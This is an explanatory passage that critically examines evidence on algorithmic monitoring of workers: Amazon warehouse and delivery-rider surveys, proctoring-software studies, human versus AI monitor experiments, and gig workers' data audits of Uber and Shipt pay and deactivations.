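The researchers had no staff list to sample from, so they bought Facebook adverts aimed at people who named Amazon as their employer or lived near its warehouses. They offered a chance to win one of fifteen $175 gift cards. To catch impostors, they asked which warehouse people worked in, included an invented warehouse code in the question, and excluded anyone who gave it as an answer. About 3,700 people opened the survey, and 2,369 said they were current frontline workers. Roughly a third of those workers gave up before the halfway point.

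Gutelius and Pinto set some of the answers beside those from a separate survey of American warehouse workers in general.

| Always or most of the time | Amazon | All warehouses |
|---|---|---|
| Technology can tell when they aren't working | 77% | 47% |
| Technology measures their speed in detail | 72% | 58% |
| The company ranks their pace against co-workers' | 58% | 46% |

The other survey offered different answer options, including "usually", which Gutelius and Pinto counted as "most of the time". That might explain some of the smaller gaps, but probably not a gap of 30 points. Of the workers, 45% thought Amazon used the monitoring mainly to control or discipline them, and 36% thought it was mainly to develop their skills.

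Forty-one percent said they had been injured while working there. The share rose with how often people felt pressure to work faster, from 26% of those who never felt it to 53% of those who felt it always or most of the time. The share reporting burnout rose more steeply, from 15% to 78%.

These injury figures are far higher than the official ones. Amazon reported 6.7 injuries per 100 workers for 2022, while 31.6% of surveyed workers who had been at the company for a year or less said they had been injured. Under-reporting explains part of the gap, since about a third of injured workers told nobody. But 64% of injured workers told a supervisor or the company, and 64% of 31.6% is still about 20%, three times the official rate.

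Gutelius and Pinto doubt that definitions explain most of the rest, because workers ticked the kinds of injury that regulators use, such as sprains and cuts. This isn't very convincing, because the official count also depends on how serious an injury is and excludes a cut that needs only a plaster.

Injured workers may also have been more likely to click on the survey's advert. Among workers with less than six months at Amazon, 31% reported an injury, compared with 33% of those with six months to a year. If the risk of injury were steady, a much higher share of the second group should have been injured, because they had worked there much longer. The small difference could also mean that most injuries happen in the first few weeks, or that injured people soon leave.

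Gutelius and Pinto adjusted the results to match the workforce by sex and ethnicity. Black women, for example, were 34% of the women in Amazon's figures but 18% of the women in the sample, so their answers counted for more. That can't correct for a difference between injured and uninjured people of the same sex and ethnicity. If injured workers were twice as likely to take part, and p is the true share with an injury, the survey would show

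2p ÷ (2p + (1 − p))

For this to equal 41%, p would have to be 26%. Still, not everyone in the sample had a grievance, because 64% agreed that safety was a high priority at Amazon and 61% said they could meet their targets without risking their health.

Amazon made a weaker objection to an earlier survey, in which 66% of 145 workers on Staten Island said their regular duties caused them physical pain. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *‘Intense work pace’ at Amazon warehouses may increase risk of workers developing*, a spokesperson pointed out that only about 3% of the workforce there had taken part. That percentage hardly matters, because a random sample of 145 would have a margin of error of about eight points whether the warehouse employed 5,000 people or 50,000. Amazon would have done better to question how the organisers had picked the 145 workers.

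### Finding delivery riders

A sampling frame is a list of everyone in a group, from which researchers can pick people at random. A benefits agency has one for its claimants, but Bousmah, Poperl and colleagues (2026) explain in *Santé et conditions de vie et de travail des livreurs des plateformes* that there is none for French delivery riders. The national business register mixes riders with other couriers and keeps the names of people who have stopped. The platforms are reluctant to share their data, which would be misleading anyway because about three-quarters of the riders in the study rented an account from somebody else. An emailed questionnaire might reach the account's owner, whose interests differ from the rider's.

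The team therefore sent interviewers, some of them current or former riders, to the places in Paris and Bordeaux where riders wait for orders. Between January and July 2025 they questioned 1,004 people in several languages, for 44 minutes on average. About 74% said they felt obliged to follow the platform's instructions for fear of losing access to the app, and about as many felt that the platform watched everything they did. Roughly 59% reported at least one accident while working.

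An earlier study, *Livreurs à Nantes des plateformes de livraison instantanée* (2022), gives the main argument for this approach, which is that online surveys attract only the riders who are keen to describe their experience. Its interviewers tried to question everyone they met and were told not to give up too quickly on reluctant riders.

Street interviews over-represent people who work long hours, because they are easier to find. Suppose half of all riders work 20 hours a week and half work 60, for an average of 40. An interviewer who turns up at random is three times as likely to meet someone from the second group, so the riders she meets will average 50 hours. The average of 63 hours that Bousmah and colleagues report may therefore be too high for riders as a whole, unless they adjusted for this. The interviews may also over-represent riders who were having a slow day, since stopping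 to talk for 44 minutes could mean missing an order.

Some of the interviews took place at associations that support riders, according to Médecins du Monde's *Étude SANTÉ-COURSE* (2026), a summary by the medical charity that helped run the survey. This could affect the results. In Paris, 74% of riders who used the local riders' centre had health cover, compared with 48% of the others. Overall, 54% of the Paris sample had cover, which implies that about a quarter of them used the centre. If only one in twenty of all Paris riders uses it, the true share with cover would be about 49%.

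In a second survey, Chaire Logistics City (2026), a research group at Gustave Eiffel University, found that riders in Paris and Lyon averaged 18 deliveries a day in October 2025. Bousmah and colleagues found a similar workload of 413 deliveries a month, or about 16 a day for someone who works six days a week. This similarity makes it less likely that either sample is very unusual, but it doesn't prove that either survey's findings on fear or accidents are accurate.

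### Memory and wording

People find it hard to remember how much they worked. When Bousmah and colleagues asked 305 Deliveroo riders about their usual hours and days, the answers came to 65.6 hours a week. A calculation based partly on the riders' own apps gave 57.3 hours a week for the previous month.

The researchers deny that the gap shows exaggeration. One figure describes a usual week and the other a particular month, which may have included illness or a holiday. The app would also be missing some hours for a rider who had recently switched accounts. These are good reasons for a gap, but riders may also have overstated their hours somewhat. Both figures are far above a normal working week. Accidents are harder to check because the question covered a rider's whole career and people tend to forget minor falls.

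Small changes in wording also matter, and some crept in between the French questionnaire and its summary.

| Statement put to riders | How Médecins du Monde summarised the answers |
|---|---|
| The platform gives you information on how it allocates deliveries | 63% don't know how platforms allocate deliveries |
| You set your own goals when working on the platform | 54% say they are free to choose how they do their work |
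| The platform's instructions give you the impression that it monitors all your actions | 74% feel that the platform is watching them constantly |

A rider might have worked out how the app allocates jobs without the company telling him, and he can set himself a goal of €80 a day without having any say over the route. The statement about fear has a different flaw, because it gave fear of losing access as the reason riders felt obliged to follow instructions. A rider who felt obliged for another reason, such as needing the money, could not answer accurately. Similarly, Gutelius and Pinto found that 69% of workers had taken unpaid time off in the past month because of "pain or exhaustion", but that figure includes people who were only tired.

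### What managers say

Workers can describe how monitoring feels, but they may not know what software their employer has bought. For *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) asked over 6,000 middle managers in six countries about the software their firms had. In the United States, 90% said their firm had at least one tool that instructs, monitors or evaluates workers, compared with an average of 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan.

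The definition covers 15 uses, and a firm that only draws up its rota by software counts as much as one that listens to phone calls. The OECD attributes the high totals to this breadth. Tools that evaluate workers were much less common in the four European countries, at 35%. Across all six countries, only 14% of managers reported software that penalises poor performance.

The managers' worries were close to those of the people they manage. Nearly two-thirds of those whose firms used the software had at least one concern. 27% said they couldn't follow the reasoning behind its decisions, and the same share thought it didn't protect workers' health properly. But 60% said it improved their own decisions, and almost two-thirds said their firms consulted workers about it. Workers might describe that consultation differently. *Algorithmic management*, UNI Europa's survey of about 1,400 European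 workers, reports in its headline that one in three are "left in the dark". However, UNI Europa is a trade union federation and may have reached mainly people with strong views on the subject.

### Students in proctored exams

A university knows which students sat an exam under online proctoring and could survey a random sample, but published research has mostly relied on volunteers. In *Examining the Examiners* (2021), David Balash and colleagues analysed reviews that students had posted about proctoring companies' browser extensions, then surveyed 102 people who had sat such exams. Students worried about how much information they had to give these companies and how personal it was. Many also accepted the software as a reasonable trade-off for avoiding an exam hall during the Covid-19 pandemic.

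The reviews are skewed toward complaints because people write them when they are annoyed, and the survey's 102 answers would leave a margin of error of up to ten percentage points even in a random sample. The results are also hard to apply today, because students who can safely take an exam in a hall may be less willing to accept the software than students were during the pandemic.

Balash and colleagues thought students' trust in their university, and its power over them, might discourage them from objecting. Establishing whether the software recognises every face equally well also requires technical tests rather than students' opinions.

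Instructors usually decide whether to use the software. *Educators' Perspectives of Using (or Not Using) Online Exam Proctoring* (2023), by the same group, reports a survey of instructors at one American university. Of the more than 3,400 contacted, 125 replied. Of those who replied, 21% had used proctoring services, and 35% of these users, or about nine people, planned to continue after teaching returned to normal.

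In this survey, the researchers had a good list of instructors, but most of them didn't reply. The true share of users could be anywhere from about 1% to 97%, depending on how the others would have answered, though neither extreme is plausible. Telephoning a small random sample of those who didn't reply would have helped more than sending another thousand emails.

### Experiments with human and software monitors

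A survey can't easily show whether people object to monitoring by software in particular, because closely monitored workers also tend to have different jobs and bosses. Experimenters avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to different kinds of monitor. This spreads people who hate being watched roughly evenly across the groups, so if the groups later differ by more than chance would produce, the monitor is the likely cause.

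*Algorithmic Versus Human Surveillance Leads to Lower Perceptions of Autonomy and Increased Resistance* (2024), by Rachel Schlund and Emily Zitek, reports four experiments of this kind with nearly 1,200 participants. In two of the experiments, people thought up ideas for a theme park during a video call. Some believed a research assistant was monitoring them, and others believed an AI was. Partway through, the supposed monitor told them they weren't producing enough ideas and should try harder.

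In one of these experiments, more than 30% of the participants with the AI monitor criticised the surveillance afterwards, compared with about 7% of those with the human one. The AI monitor fairly clearly drew more criticism, but with around 60 to 80 people in each group, the observed gap of 23 points could reflect a true gap of anywhere between about 10 and 35. In both experiments, people who thought an AI was watching also produced fewer ideas.

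The other two experiments were further from real monitoring. In one, 107 people recalled a time when a person or an algorithm had monitored them. Random assignment works less well there, because the researchers could choose which kind of memory to ask for but couldn't control what had happened. In the other, 814 people imagined working in a call centre. Those who imagined being monitored by an algorithm felt less autonomy and were more inclined to resist, but the difference shrank when the researchers said the monitoring was meant to help employees improve.

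Earlier experiments had suggested the opposite. In *Humans judge, algorithms nudge*, Raveendhran and Fast (2021) found in five experiments that people accepted tracking more readily when only technology did it. Participants worried less about being judged, and so felt freer.

The two results may be compatible. Raveendhran and Fast asked whether people would accept tracking with no human observer, which could feel like wearing a step counter. In Schlund and Zitek's theme park study, a monitor judged participants' work and told them it wasn't good enough. Both pairs of researchers think people mind monitoring less when it gives them useful information than when it controls them. If so, the 45% of Amazon workers who see the system as a means of control may react to the same scanner quite differently from the 36% who see it as a means of training.

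A short task also leaves out most of what makes monitoring matter at work. Nobody in the theme park experiments could lose a job, had to keep up the pace for ten hours a day, or risked hurting their back. People who are new to an AI monitor might get used to it, or come to resent it more. Comparing a human monitor with an AI one is also artificial, since employers rarely choose between them. In Gutelius and Pinto's survey, 78% of workers said supervisors monitored them, 65% said video cameras did and 46% said computers did, so many were monitored in more than one way.

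### Does monitoring cause injuries?

Regulators in Washington State alleged a direct connection between Amazon's monitoring of its workers and their muscle and joint disorders. Fortune (2023) reported that Amazon called such allegations inaccurate and was contesting them. The link between pressure and injury in Gutelius and Pinto's survey seems to support the regulators, but it could have several other explanations.

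The injury may have come before the pressure, since a worker with a damaged shoulder finds the same target harder to meet. A worker who dislikes the job might be readier to report both. Or pressure and injury may have a common cause, such as heavy lifting. Suppose Amazon had two kinds of job with 1,000 workers each. In the heavy job, 80% feel pressure and 60% get injured; in the light job, both figures are 20%. Within each job, workers are equally likely to get hurt whether or not they feel pressure. Across both jobs, though, 52% of those who feel pressure get injured, compared with 28% of those who don't.

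| | Feel pressure | Injured | Don't feel pressure | Injured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy job | 800 | 480 | 200 | 120 |
| Light job | 200 | 40 | 800 | 160 |
| Total | 1,000 | 520 (52%) | 1,000 | 280 (28%) |

Pressure has no effect on injuries in this invented example, yet the totals nearly match the real survey's 53% and 26%. The actual differences between workplaces were smaller than in the example. In Amazon's fulfilment centres, where staff pick and pack orders, 43% of workers reported an injury, compared with 33% in its sorting centres. So the type of building can't explain the whole gap, though differences between jobs in the same building might explain more of it.

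Differences in riders' experience can mislead in the same way. Human Rights Watch (2026) cites research from Dresden in which delivery riders had nearly one traffic accident a year on average, but about five in their first year. If new riders also worry more about the app, a survey would find more accidents among worried riders even if worry made nobody ride faster.

Gutelius and Pinto's injury comparison also concerns pressure, which isn't the same as monitoring. A worker can feel pressure from a shouting supervisor, or feel none from a scanner that times her work. Among workers who said the job had harmed their physical health, 40% blamed the way Amazon monitored them or their performance, 26% thought the monitoring might be connected and 34% said it wasn't.

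Surveying the same people several times helps establish what came first. *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance* (van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden, 2025) surveyed 435 European online workers in three waves about whether they complied with monitoring or found ways round it. A similar survey of warehouse workers could measure pressure in January and injuries in June, excluding anyone already hurt in January. To separate the effects of pressure from those of heavy lifting, it would also need to record each person's job, hours and experience.

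Dated records would be better still. Gutelius and Pinto cite a study by Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2023) that used monthly injury data from Amazon's warehouses and found more sprains and strains in busy periods such as Prime Day, the company's annual sale. The buildings and most of the equipment stay the same from month to month, which rules out many alternative explanations. But busy periods can also bring longer shifts and inexperienced staff, and the study measured the effects of a busy month rather than of monitoring.

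A researcher would need to know when each warehouse tightened monitoring to isolate its effect on injuries. Suppose strains rise from 5 to 8 per 100 workers in a warehouse that starts ranking its staff, and from 5 to 6 over the same months in a similar warehouse that doesn't. The ranking would then account for about two of the three extra injuries per 100 workers. The estimate would be more reliable if the company introduced ranking in random order across its warehouses, since it might otherwise start with those where work was already speeding up.

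Company injury records omit injuries that workers don't report. Of the injured workers in the Amazon survey who told nobody, 25% said they feared negative consequences. If stricter monitoring made more people afraid to report injuries, the recorded rate could fall while the true rate rose. The researcher would therefore also have to confidentially survey a random sample of workers before and after the change.

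## Data that gig workers collect about pay and dismissal

Delivery and ride-hailing apps record every job, but each worker sees only a small part of that data. Some drivers and couriers have therefore begun to pool their records. They demand copies from the company, take screenshots, or let other software log in to their accounts and copy their job history. Someone then has to put thousands of records into the same format before anyone can compare them.

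### Asking the company for its records

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people in the EU and Britain can make a data access request, a legal demand for a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them. The EU's Platform Work Directive adds rights specific to gig work apps.

Drivers can find it difficult to get all the data they request. Brahim Ben Ali, who drove for Uber in France until 2019, says the company refused his requests or met them only in part, according to Swissinfo's *‘I’ll be AI’s worst nightmare’*. Paul-Olivier Dehaye, a mathematician in Geneva who helps drivers with requests, struggled even to find out where to send them, and says there was "always something missing" from the replies. The data he obtained showed that Uber recorded how long drivers waited, where they were before they accepted a job and how many jobs they rejected.

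Some drivers took Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company, to court in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters. The city's Court of Appeal ruled on the drivers' requests to both companies on 4 April 2023. WageIndicator's *April 2023* summarises a case in which Uber had deactivated six drivers, accusing them of fraud or other harmful activity. When they asked for more information, Uber sent a general description of their data as a PDF. The court held that drivers must receive enough information to understand or challenge such a decision. It also held that a PDF doesn't count as machine-readable, and gave Uber a month to comply.

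The Ola drivers had asked about a "fraud probability score" and an "earning profile" that the company kept on them. Privacy International's *Dutch court rules Uber and Ola Cabs drivers are employees* reports that the court ordered disclosure of the data and profiling behind such scores, and rejected the argument that this would weaken the companies' security and expose trade secrets. (Despite that title, the rulings concerned data, not employment status.) Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that in October 2023 the court found that Uber had still not complied and ordered it to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day.

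### The audit of Uber

Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit group founded by the former Uber driver James Farrar, makes data access requests for drivers who authorise it to. Binns, Stein and colleagues analysed Uber's replies for 258 British drivers in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. Each reply contained 40 to 45 files from different parts of Uber's systems. No trip number linked payments to journeys, so the researchers had to match them by time.

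The researchers worked with the group for two years, partly in its offices, and held a session in which 15 drivers looked at graphs of the data and said what they wanted to know. One driver had asked a passenger what she paid and learned it was £64, of which he received £32. Others blamed new drivers for longer waits, or suspected that the app withheld jobs from drivers who had refused some. The researchers turned these concerns into questions about Uber's cut, waiting time and acceptance rates.

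Drivers also cared about what counted as working time. Uber counts the time from accepting a job to dropping off the passenger. An employment tribunal also counted the time a driver spends logged in and ready for a job, and the Supreme Court upheld its view in 2021. Drivers called the graph line based on the tribunal's definition "the real line". From 2020 to 2024, average pay was £29.46 an hour by Uber's definition and £15.98 by the tribunal's, before fuel, insurance and other costs.

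The audit compares drivers' pay before and after Uber introduced dynamic pricing, which it announced in London in February 2023 and extended across the country by that summer. Previously, fares depended on time and distance, and Uber kept a fixed percentage, first 20% and later 25%. Under dynamic pricing, software sets the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip.

| Average pay per hour, adjusted for inflation | Year before | Year after | Change |
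|---|---|---|---|
| Tribunal's definition | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Uber's definition | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

Most of the fall under the tribunal's definition seems to come from drivers waiting longer. Dividing the first row by the second gives the approximate share of logged-in time that drivers spent on jobs, which fell from 60% to 53%. A driver logged in for 40 hours a week would wait nearly three hours longer. Binns and colleagues put the increase at over an hour a week since 2022, and found that in most months since 2023 drivers spent longer waiting than carrying passengers. Uber doesn't pay for waiting time, so having more drivers on the road costs it very little.

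Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. Their average pay fell from £18.52 to £17.07, or 8%. Binns and colleagues call this a larger drop than the one across all drivers, but their table gives that drop as 14%. They may have adjusted only one of the two comparisons for inflation. They also report that the two groups earned similar amounts before the change and diverged afterwards. Some divergence was inevitable because the researchers had grouped the drivers by whether their pay fell.

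Drivers had complained that they could no longer guess what a trip would pay. To test this, the researchers trained a statistical model on one year's trips, using more than 60 variables such as distance and time of day, and used it to predict pay in another year. They scored the predictions with

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors ÷ sum of squared differences from the average)

A perfect model scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0. The model trained on 2021 data scored 0.84 for 2022, but the one trained on 2022 data scored −54 for 2023. The model trained on 2023 data scored 0.89 for 2024, so drivers may eventually be able to learn the new patterns.

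This evidence is weaker than it looks. The model trained on 2017 data scored 0.79 for 2023, and the one trained on 2019 data scored 0.83 for 2024. Neither should have scored so well if dynamic pricing had made the old patterns useless. The score of −54 may partly reflect an unstable model or a change in how Uber recorded its data.

### Measuring the platform's cut

After dynamic pricing began, Uber stopped showing passengers' fares in drivers' weekly reports, and it later banned drivers from asking passengers what they had paid. The replies to access requests did include fares, so the researchers could calculate Uber's cut. Its mean cut per trip was still 25%, but the median had risen to 29%. Uber kept more than half the fare on some trips, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid.

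A company's cut can look different depending on how it is calculated. Suppose passengers pay £10 and £40 for two trips, and the driver receives £8 and £24. The company's cut averages 30% per trip, but it keeps 36% of the total fares.

| | Passenger pays | Driver receives | Platform keeps | Platform's cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short trip | £10 | £8 | £2 | 20% |
| Long trip | £40 | £24 | £16 | 40% |
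| Total | £50 | £32 | £18 | 36% |

Suppose a platform takes 20% of a £10 trip and 40% of a £40 trip. It keeps £2 + £16 = £18, or 36% of the money, but its average cut per trip is 30%, because that average counts both trips equally. If it instead took 40% of the £10 trip and 20% of the £40 trip, it would keep £4 + £8 = £12, or 24% of the money, and the average would still be 30%. A company could therefore raise its share of the money from 24% to 36% while truthfully reporting that its average cut per trip hadn't changed.

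Something similar seems to have happened at Uber, which took a larger cut of more expensive trips. Binns and colleagues estimate that the amount Uber kept for each hour a driver spent on jobs rose by 38%, from £8.47 to £11.70. They don't mention adjusting for inflation, and the earlier period, from January 2020 to February 2022, includes the pandemic. Higher fares would also have increased the amount even if Uber's cut had stayed at 25%. The change in pricing therefore probably explains only part of the increase.

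The median is the middle value, so a few unusual trips hardly affect it. If a platform takes 29% of four trips and 9% of a fifth, the median is 29% and the mean is 25%. The University of Oxford's *New Oxford research reveals Uber's algorithmic pricing leaves drivers and passengers* (2025) described the change in the median as a rise in Uber's commission from about 25% to 29%. Uber replied that its average share over a week had been stable for several years, according to BBC News' *Uber fares up despite driver income decline*. Both statements can be true because the median can rise while the mean stays the same.

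The driver in the example sees only £8 and £24, so she can't work out any of these measures. Her £24 could be 80% of a £30 fare or 40% of a £60 one. Since around the end of 2024, Uber has shown drivers a weekly average of its cut, but not its cut on each trip, so she can't tell whether Uber takes a bigger cut from expensive trips. Uber also subtracts passenger discounts and some outside fees when it calculates that average, while Binns and colleagues didn't subtract them.

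### How far the audit's results apply

Uber said it didn't recognise the audit's figures and called some of the claims "totally false". It said drivers see what a trip will pay before they accept it. Its British drivers earned over £1 billion in the first three months of 2025, up from a year earlier, according to the company's statement in TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025). But total earnings can rise when more people drive, even if each driver earns less per hour.

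Uber has also argued that the researchers used incomplete and selective data, as GeekWeek's *Polscy kierowcy nie wytrzymali. Tajny algorytm obniżał im pensje* reported in 2026. This objection is better because the 258 drivers were volunteers from a workforce of about 100,000, and they had signed up with a group that campaigns against Uber's pay system. They were also younger than average, with about 58% under 40, compared with 32% of London's private hire drivers and 52% in a 2019 study that used Uber's own records.

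Volunteer bias would have to be very strong to reverse the main result. Of the 114 drivers, 93 (82%) lost pay. If drivers who lost pay were twice as likely to volunteer as the others, the true share would be about 69%. They would have to be more than four times as likely to volunteer for the true share to be below half. The sample also included only drivers who kept driving throughout both years, so it left out anyone who quit because the pay had become too low.

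The exact figure of 82% shouldn't be applied to the whole country. Worker Info Exchange does this when it cites the Oxford study as showing that 82% of Uber's British drivers earn less, according to 24 Chasa's *241 000 шофьори на Uber съдят компанията* (2026). TaxiPoint reports that the group based its estimate that these drivers lost $1.6 billion in a year on a rise in Uber's worldwide cut from 20% to 30%, but the audit found that the mean cut in Britain hadn't changed.

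Binns and colleagues accept that a before-and-after comparison can't show how much of the fall in pay came from dynamic pricing, because passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers also changed. One driver at the workshop mentioned 10,000 new drivers. If he was right, drivers would probably have waited longer for trips under the old pricing too.

The audit also depended on what Uber chose to include in the files. In February 2022, the field that had shown the passenger's fare began to show something else, and the separate commission charges disappeared. The fares returned a year later, when dynamic pricing began. The researchers therefore couldn't calculate Uber's cut for the year before dynamic pricing and had to rely on older records. Uber has the missing fares and the records of drivers who didn't volunteer, and could publish an analysis of both.

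### Screenshots from Shipt

Workers for Shipt, an American grocery delivery company owned by Target, could make a cleaner comparison because they knew the old pay formula. Shipt had paid $5 an order plus 7.5% of the order's value, but in 2020 it began to replace this with an undisclosed formula, which it said was fairer and better reflected the effort each order took. Calacci and Pentland (*Bargaining with the Black-Box*, 2022) calculated what each new order would have paid under the old formula.

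For example, a $50 order would have paid $5 + $3.75 = $8.75 under the old formula. If the worker received $7.50, the new formula cost her $1.25. A fall in demand or an influx of workers can't explain the difference, because both amounts are for the same order.

Organisers had been asking workers for screenshots of their pay and typing the figures into a spreadsheet. Calacci and Pentland replaced this with the Shipt Calculator, a phone number that workers could text their screenshots to. Software extracted the figures and could send each worker their average pay and what they would have earned under the old formula. It sometimes misread the screenshots, for example reading $16 as $6, so the researchers removed inconsistent records. They also left out workers with fewer than ten orders, which reduced the sample from 201 workers to 140, with 5,271 orders between them.

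The new formula paid workers an average of 57 cents more per order, so Shipt could have truthfully announced an average rise. But about 41% of workers earned less than they would have under the old formula, and half of those lost at least 10%. *Data Shows Shipt's "Black-Box" Algorithm Reduces Pay of 40% of Workers* describes an earlier count by the campaign, in which 41% of 213 workers also earned less, so the result doesn't seem to depend on which records the researchers removed.

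The workers' screenshots couldn't show whether the new formula was unfair. If it rewarded effort, as Shipt claimed, workers who usually got expensive orders that were quick to pack and deliver would lose money even if it worked as intended. Checking Shipt's claim would require the distance and shopping time for each order, which the screenshots didn't include.

The study's hourly pay figures are rougher. Calacci and Pentland estimated that workers earned less than their state's minimum wage, before tips, in 35% of shifts. They measured each shift from the first delivery of the day to the last. This lowers the hourly estimate by including breaks and any work for other apps, but raises it by leaving out the time spent on the first order.

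### Comparing two drivers' offers

In September 2026 Worker Info Exchange's international foundation brought a collective claim against Uber in Amsterdam covering about 241,000 drivers, according to the Irish Examiner's *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm*. The claimants allege that Uber uses each driver's history to predict the lowest pay they will accept. Uber denies this and says that pay depends on the trip.

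Kola Oba, a driver in London, compared phones with a colleague when Uber's app offered them both the same job. The app offered the colleague £27 and Oba £23, according to The Insider's *Водители Uber подали в суд первый в своем роде иск*. Oba thinks he got less because he had often accepted low-paying trips. Uber attributes such differences to location data, dynamic pricing, promotions and testing.

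One pair of offers can't show who is right, but drivers could repeat the comparison. Suppose they collected 100 pairs of unequal offers. Each pair would be for the same job, sent to two drivers parked side by side, one who often accepts low pay and one who seldom does. If their histories of accepting low pay made no difference, the first driver would get the lower offer in about 50 pairs, and the number would fall between 40 and 60 about 95% of the time. A result of 70 would be hard to explain by chance. Drivers would also need to record any promotions, since Uber might offer them to only some drivers.

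The pooled records are less suited to this question, because they show what each driver earned from his jobs, not what the app would have offered somebody else. Autoblog.nl's *Uber-chauffeurs zijn klaar met AI en klagen Uber aan* reports that the claimants also rely on an analysis by Oxera, a consultancy, which found that British drivers' income had fallen by an average of about £5,300 a year since 2021. This fall, like the one in the Oxford audit, could have several causes besides personalised pay.

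### Wages lost to deactivation

When a driver is deactivated, she may lose both her income and the records she needs to claim it back, because her earnings statements are in the app. Washington State law lets ride-hailing drivers appeal against deactivation and recover lost pay. The usual calculation divides a driver's earnings over the 12 weeks before deactivation by 84 days, then multiplies the result by the number of days she was locked out. A driver who earned $8,400 in those weeks and lost access for 60 days would be owed $100 × 60 = $6,000, plus 12% interest. If she had spent four of the 12 weeks visiting family and earned only $5,600, she would be owed $4,000 plus interest.

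The rules count a driver's earnings as $200 a day if the company neither provides earnings records nor accepts the driver's evidence. The company therefore has a reason to release the records of any driver who earned less.

Staff at the state's largest drivers' union used to photograph 12 weeks of statements on each driver's phone, and its legal team typed the figures into a spreadsheet. *FareShare* (Rao, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes software built with the union to replace this work. The driver signs in to her Uber or Lyft account through an outside data company, which copies her trip history, and a lawyer enters the dates of the deactivation. With the software, collecting the data took two or three minutes of staff time instead of 20 to 25, and producing a report took about two minutes instead of two to three hours.

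In practice the union saved less time than this, because its staff kept taking screenshots as additional evidence. They also had good reason not to rely on the software alone, since 35 of the 178 accounts that 122 users connected in its first three months (20%) failed to transfer their data. Most of the failures involved Uber accounts, and the union's lawyers couldn't fix them. When the transfer worked, the lawyers could also check the company's records. In one case the company had left out a trip, and the lawyers used its coordinates to show that it had taken place in Vancouver, Washington.

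FareShare calculates how much a deactivation cost a driver, but it can't show whether the deactivation was wrong. To establish that, the union has to investigate each case and ask the company for its reasons. Between July 2021 and December 2023, 80% of the drivers who qualified for the union's representation had their deactivations overturned. As with benefit appeals, the error rate among all deactivations may be quite different from the rate among these cases.

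Signing up frightened some drivers because Uber sometimes sent a warning that someone had logged in from Chicago when the driver was in Seattle, and they worried that the company would lock them out. The university's consent form also put people off, especially if they didn't read English well, and some drivers missed the button that shared their data with the union. Organisers wanted sharing to be the default, with staff explaining the terms in person. That would give the lawyers more complete records. But the lawyers like to have a driver's entire trip history, including locations, and a driver who needs the union's help to get her job back may find it hard to refuse.

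## Technical tests of what students reported about exam proctoring

A delivery rider can keep a record of what the app paid her, but a student shut out by exam software usually sees only an error message, which may name the wrong cause. When the law student Areeb Khan tried to log in for a practice bar exam in 2020, he got a message that the software couldn't identify his face because of poor lighting, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Online exams raise concerns of racial bias in facial recognition*. Extra light didn't help, and he even tried his bathroom, the brightest room in his flat. He began to suspect that the software had trouble with his dark skin. Checking whether he was right required testing the software on many faces.

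### Where the software can go wrong

Proctoring software may use face recognition, which compares the student's face with the photo on her identity card, or face detection, which only checks that a face is in front of the camera. A program can do one well and the other badly, so testing recognition doesn't show whether detection works.

| Step | How an honest student can get into trouble |
|---|---|
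| Identity check | The camera blurs the card, or the software is less accurate on faces like hers |
| Face detection | Dark skin, weak light, glare on glasses, or a poor connection that breaks up the video |
| Behaviour flags | A flatmate walks in, or a disability makes her move about |
| Human review | The reviewer assumes that the software had a good reason |

Proctorio, a widely used product, combines its measurements into a suspicion score from 0 to 100. Lecturers decide how much each kind of behaviour counts (Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues, 2021, *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio*). The software also compares each student with the group's average. A student whose disability makes her move more than her classmates could therefore stand out even if every measurement were accurate. *Educational Technology*, an ethics exercise from the University of Groningen, assumes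 that proctoring software flags disabled students disproportionately, but none of the tests below measured this.

Some problems with proctoring never produce a flag, so they don't appear in counts of mistaken flags. Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences' *Online Proctoring* lists the lack of a suitable space at home among the reasons a student may be unable to take a proctored exam.

### Robin Pocornie's complaint

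Robin Pocornie was a master's student in bioinformatics at Vrije Universiteit (VU) Amsterdam in 2020-21, when Covid-19 had moved most exams online. Proctorio repeatedly showed her the messages "face not found" and "room too dark". It also interrupted her during an exam and made her log in again. She took exams with a lamp shining in her face, and suspected that the software couldn't detect her because of her dark skin. When she complained, VU asked Proctorio, which denied any discrimination and cited an outside investigation.

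With support from the Racism and Technology Center, a Dutch group, she went to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which rules on discrimination complaints. Its rulings aren't binding (NL Times, *Anti-cheating software was not biased against VU student's skin color*, 2023), but more than three quarters of its findings of discrimination lead to measures, according to a government letter published by the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2025).

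The Institute issued an interim ruling in December 2022, and PONT Data&Privacy's *First time presumption of algorithmic discrimination successfully substantiated* (2022) reprints its announcement. Pocornie had no effective way to examine the software, so the Institute let her rely on more general evidence, as the EU's Court of Justice had done in similar cases. Both sides agreed that the software had sometimes caused her trouble, and academic research showed that face detection generally works less well on darker skin. These facts created a presumption of discrimination, which VU had ten weeks to disprove.

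VU had already argued from its log data that Pocornie hadn't had unusual difficulty logging in or an unusual number of restarts. The Institute found the data incomplete, partly because they didn't include enough comparison with other students. The Institute also couldn't check the outside investigation, because Proctorio hadn't made it public.

VU then submitted a statistical report by one of its professors, according to Bits of Freedom's *Monthly update on human rights & tech* (2023). In October 2023 the Institute accepted that Pocornie had experienced no more problems than other students, and that her skin colour hadn't caused the problems she did have. Times Higher Education's *University's use of online proctor in exams 'not discriminatory'* (2023) quotes the ruling, which attributed one slow login check and a restart to other causes, "such as a poor internet connection or wearing glasses".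 The Institute added that Proctorio might still discriminate in other situations. It didn't fault VU for failing to test the software beforehand, because the university was under pressure during the pandemic and relied on the company's information.

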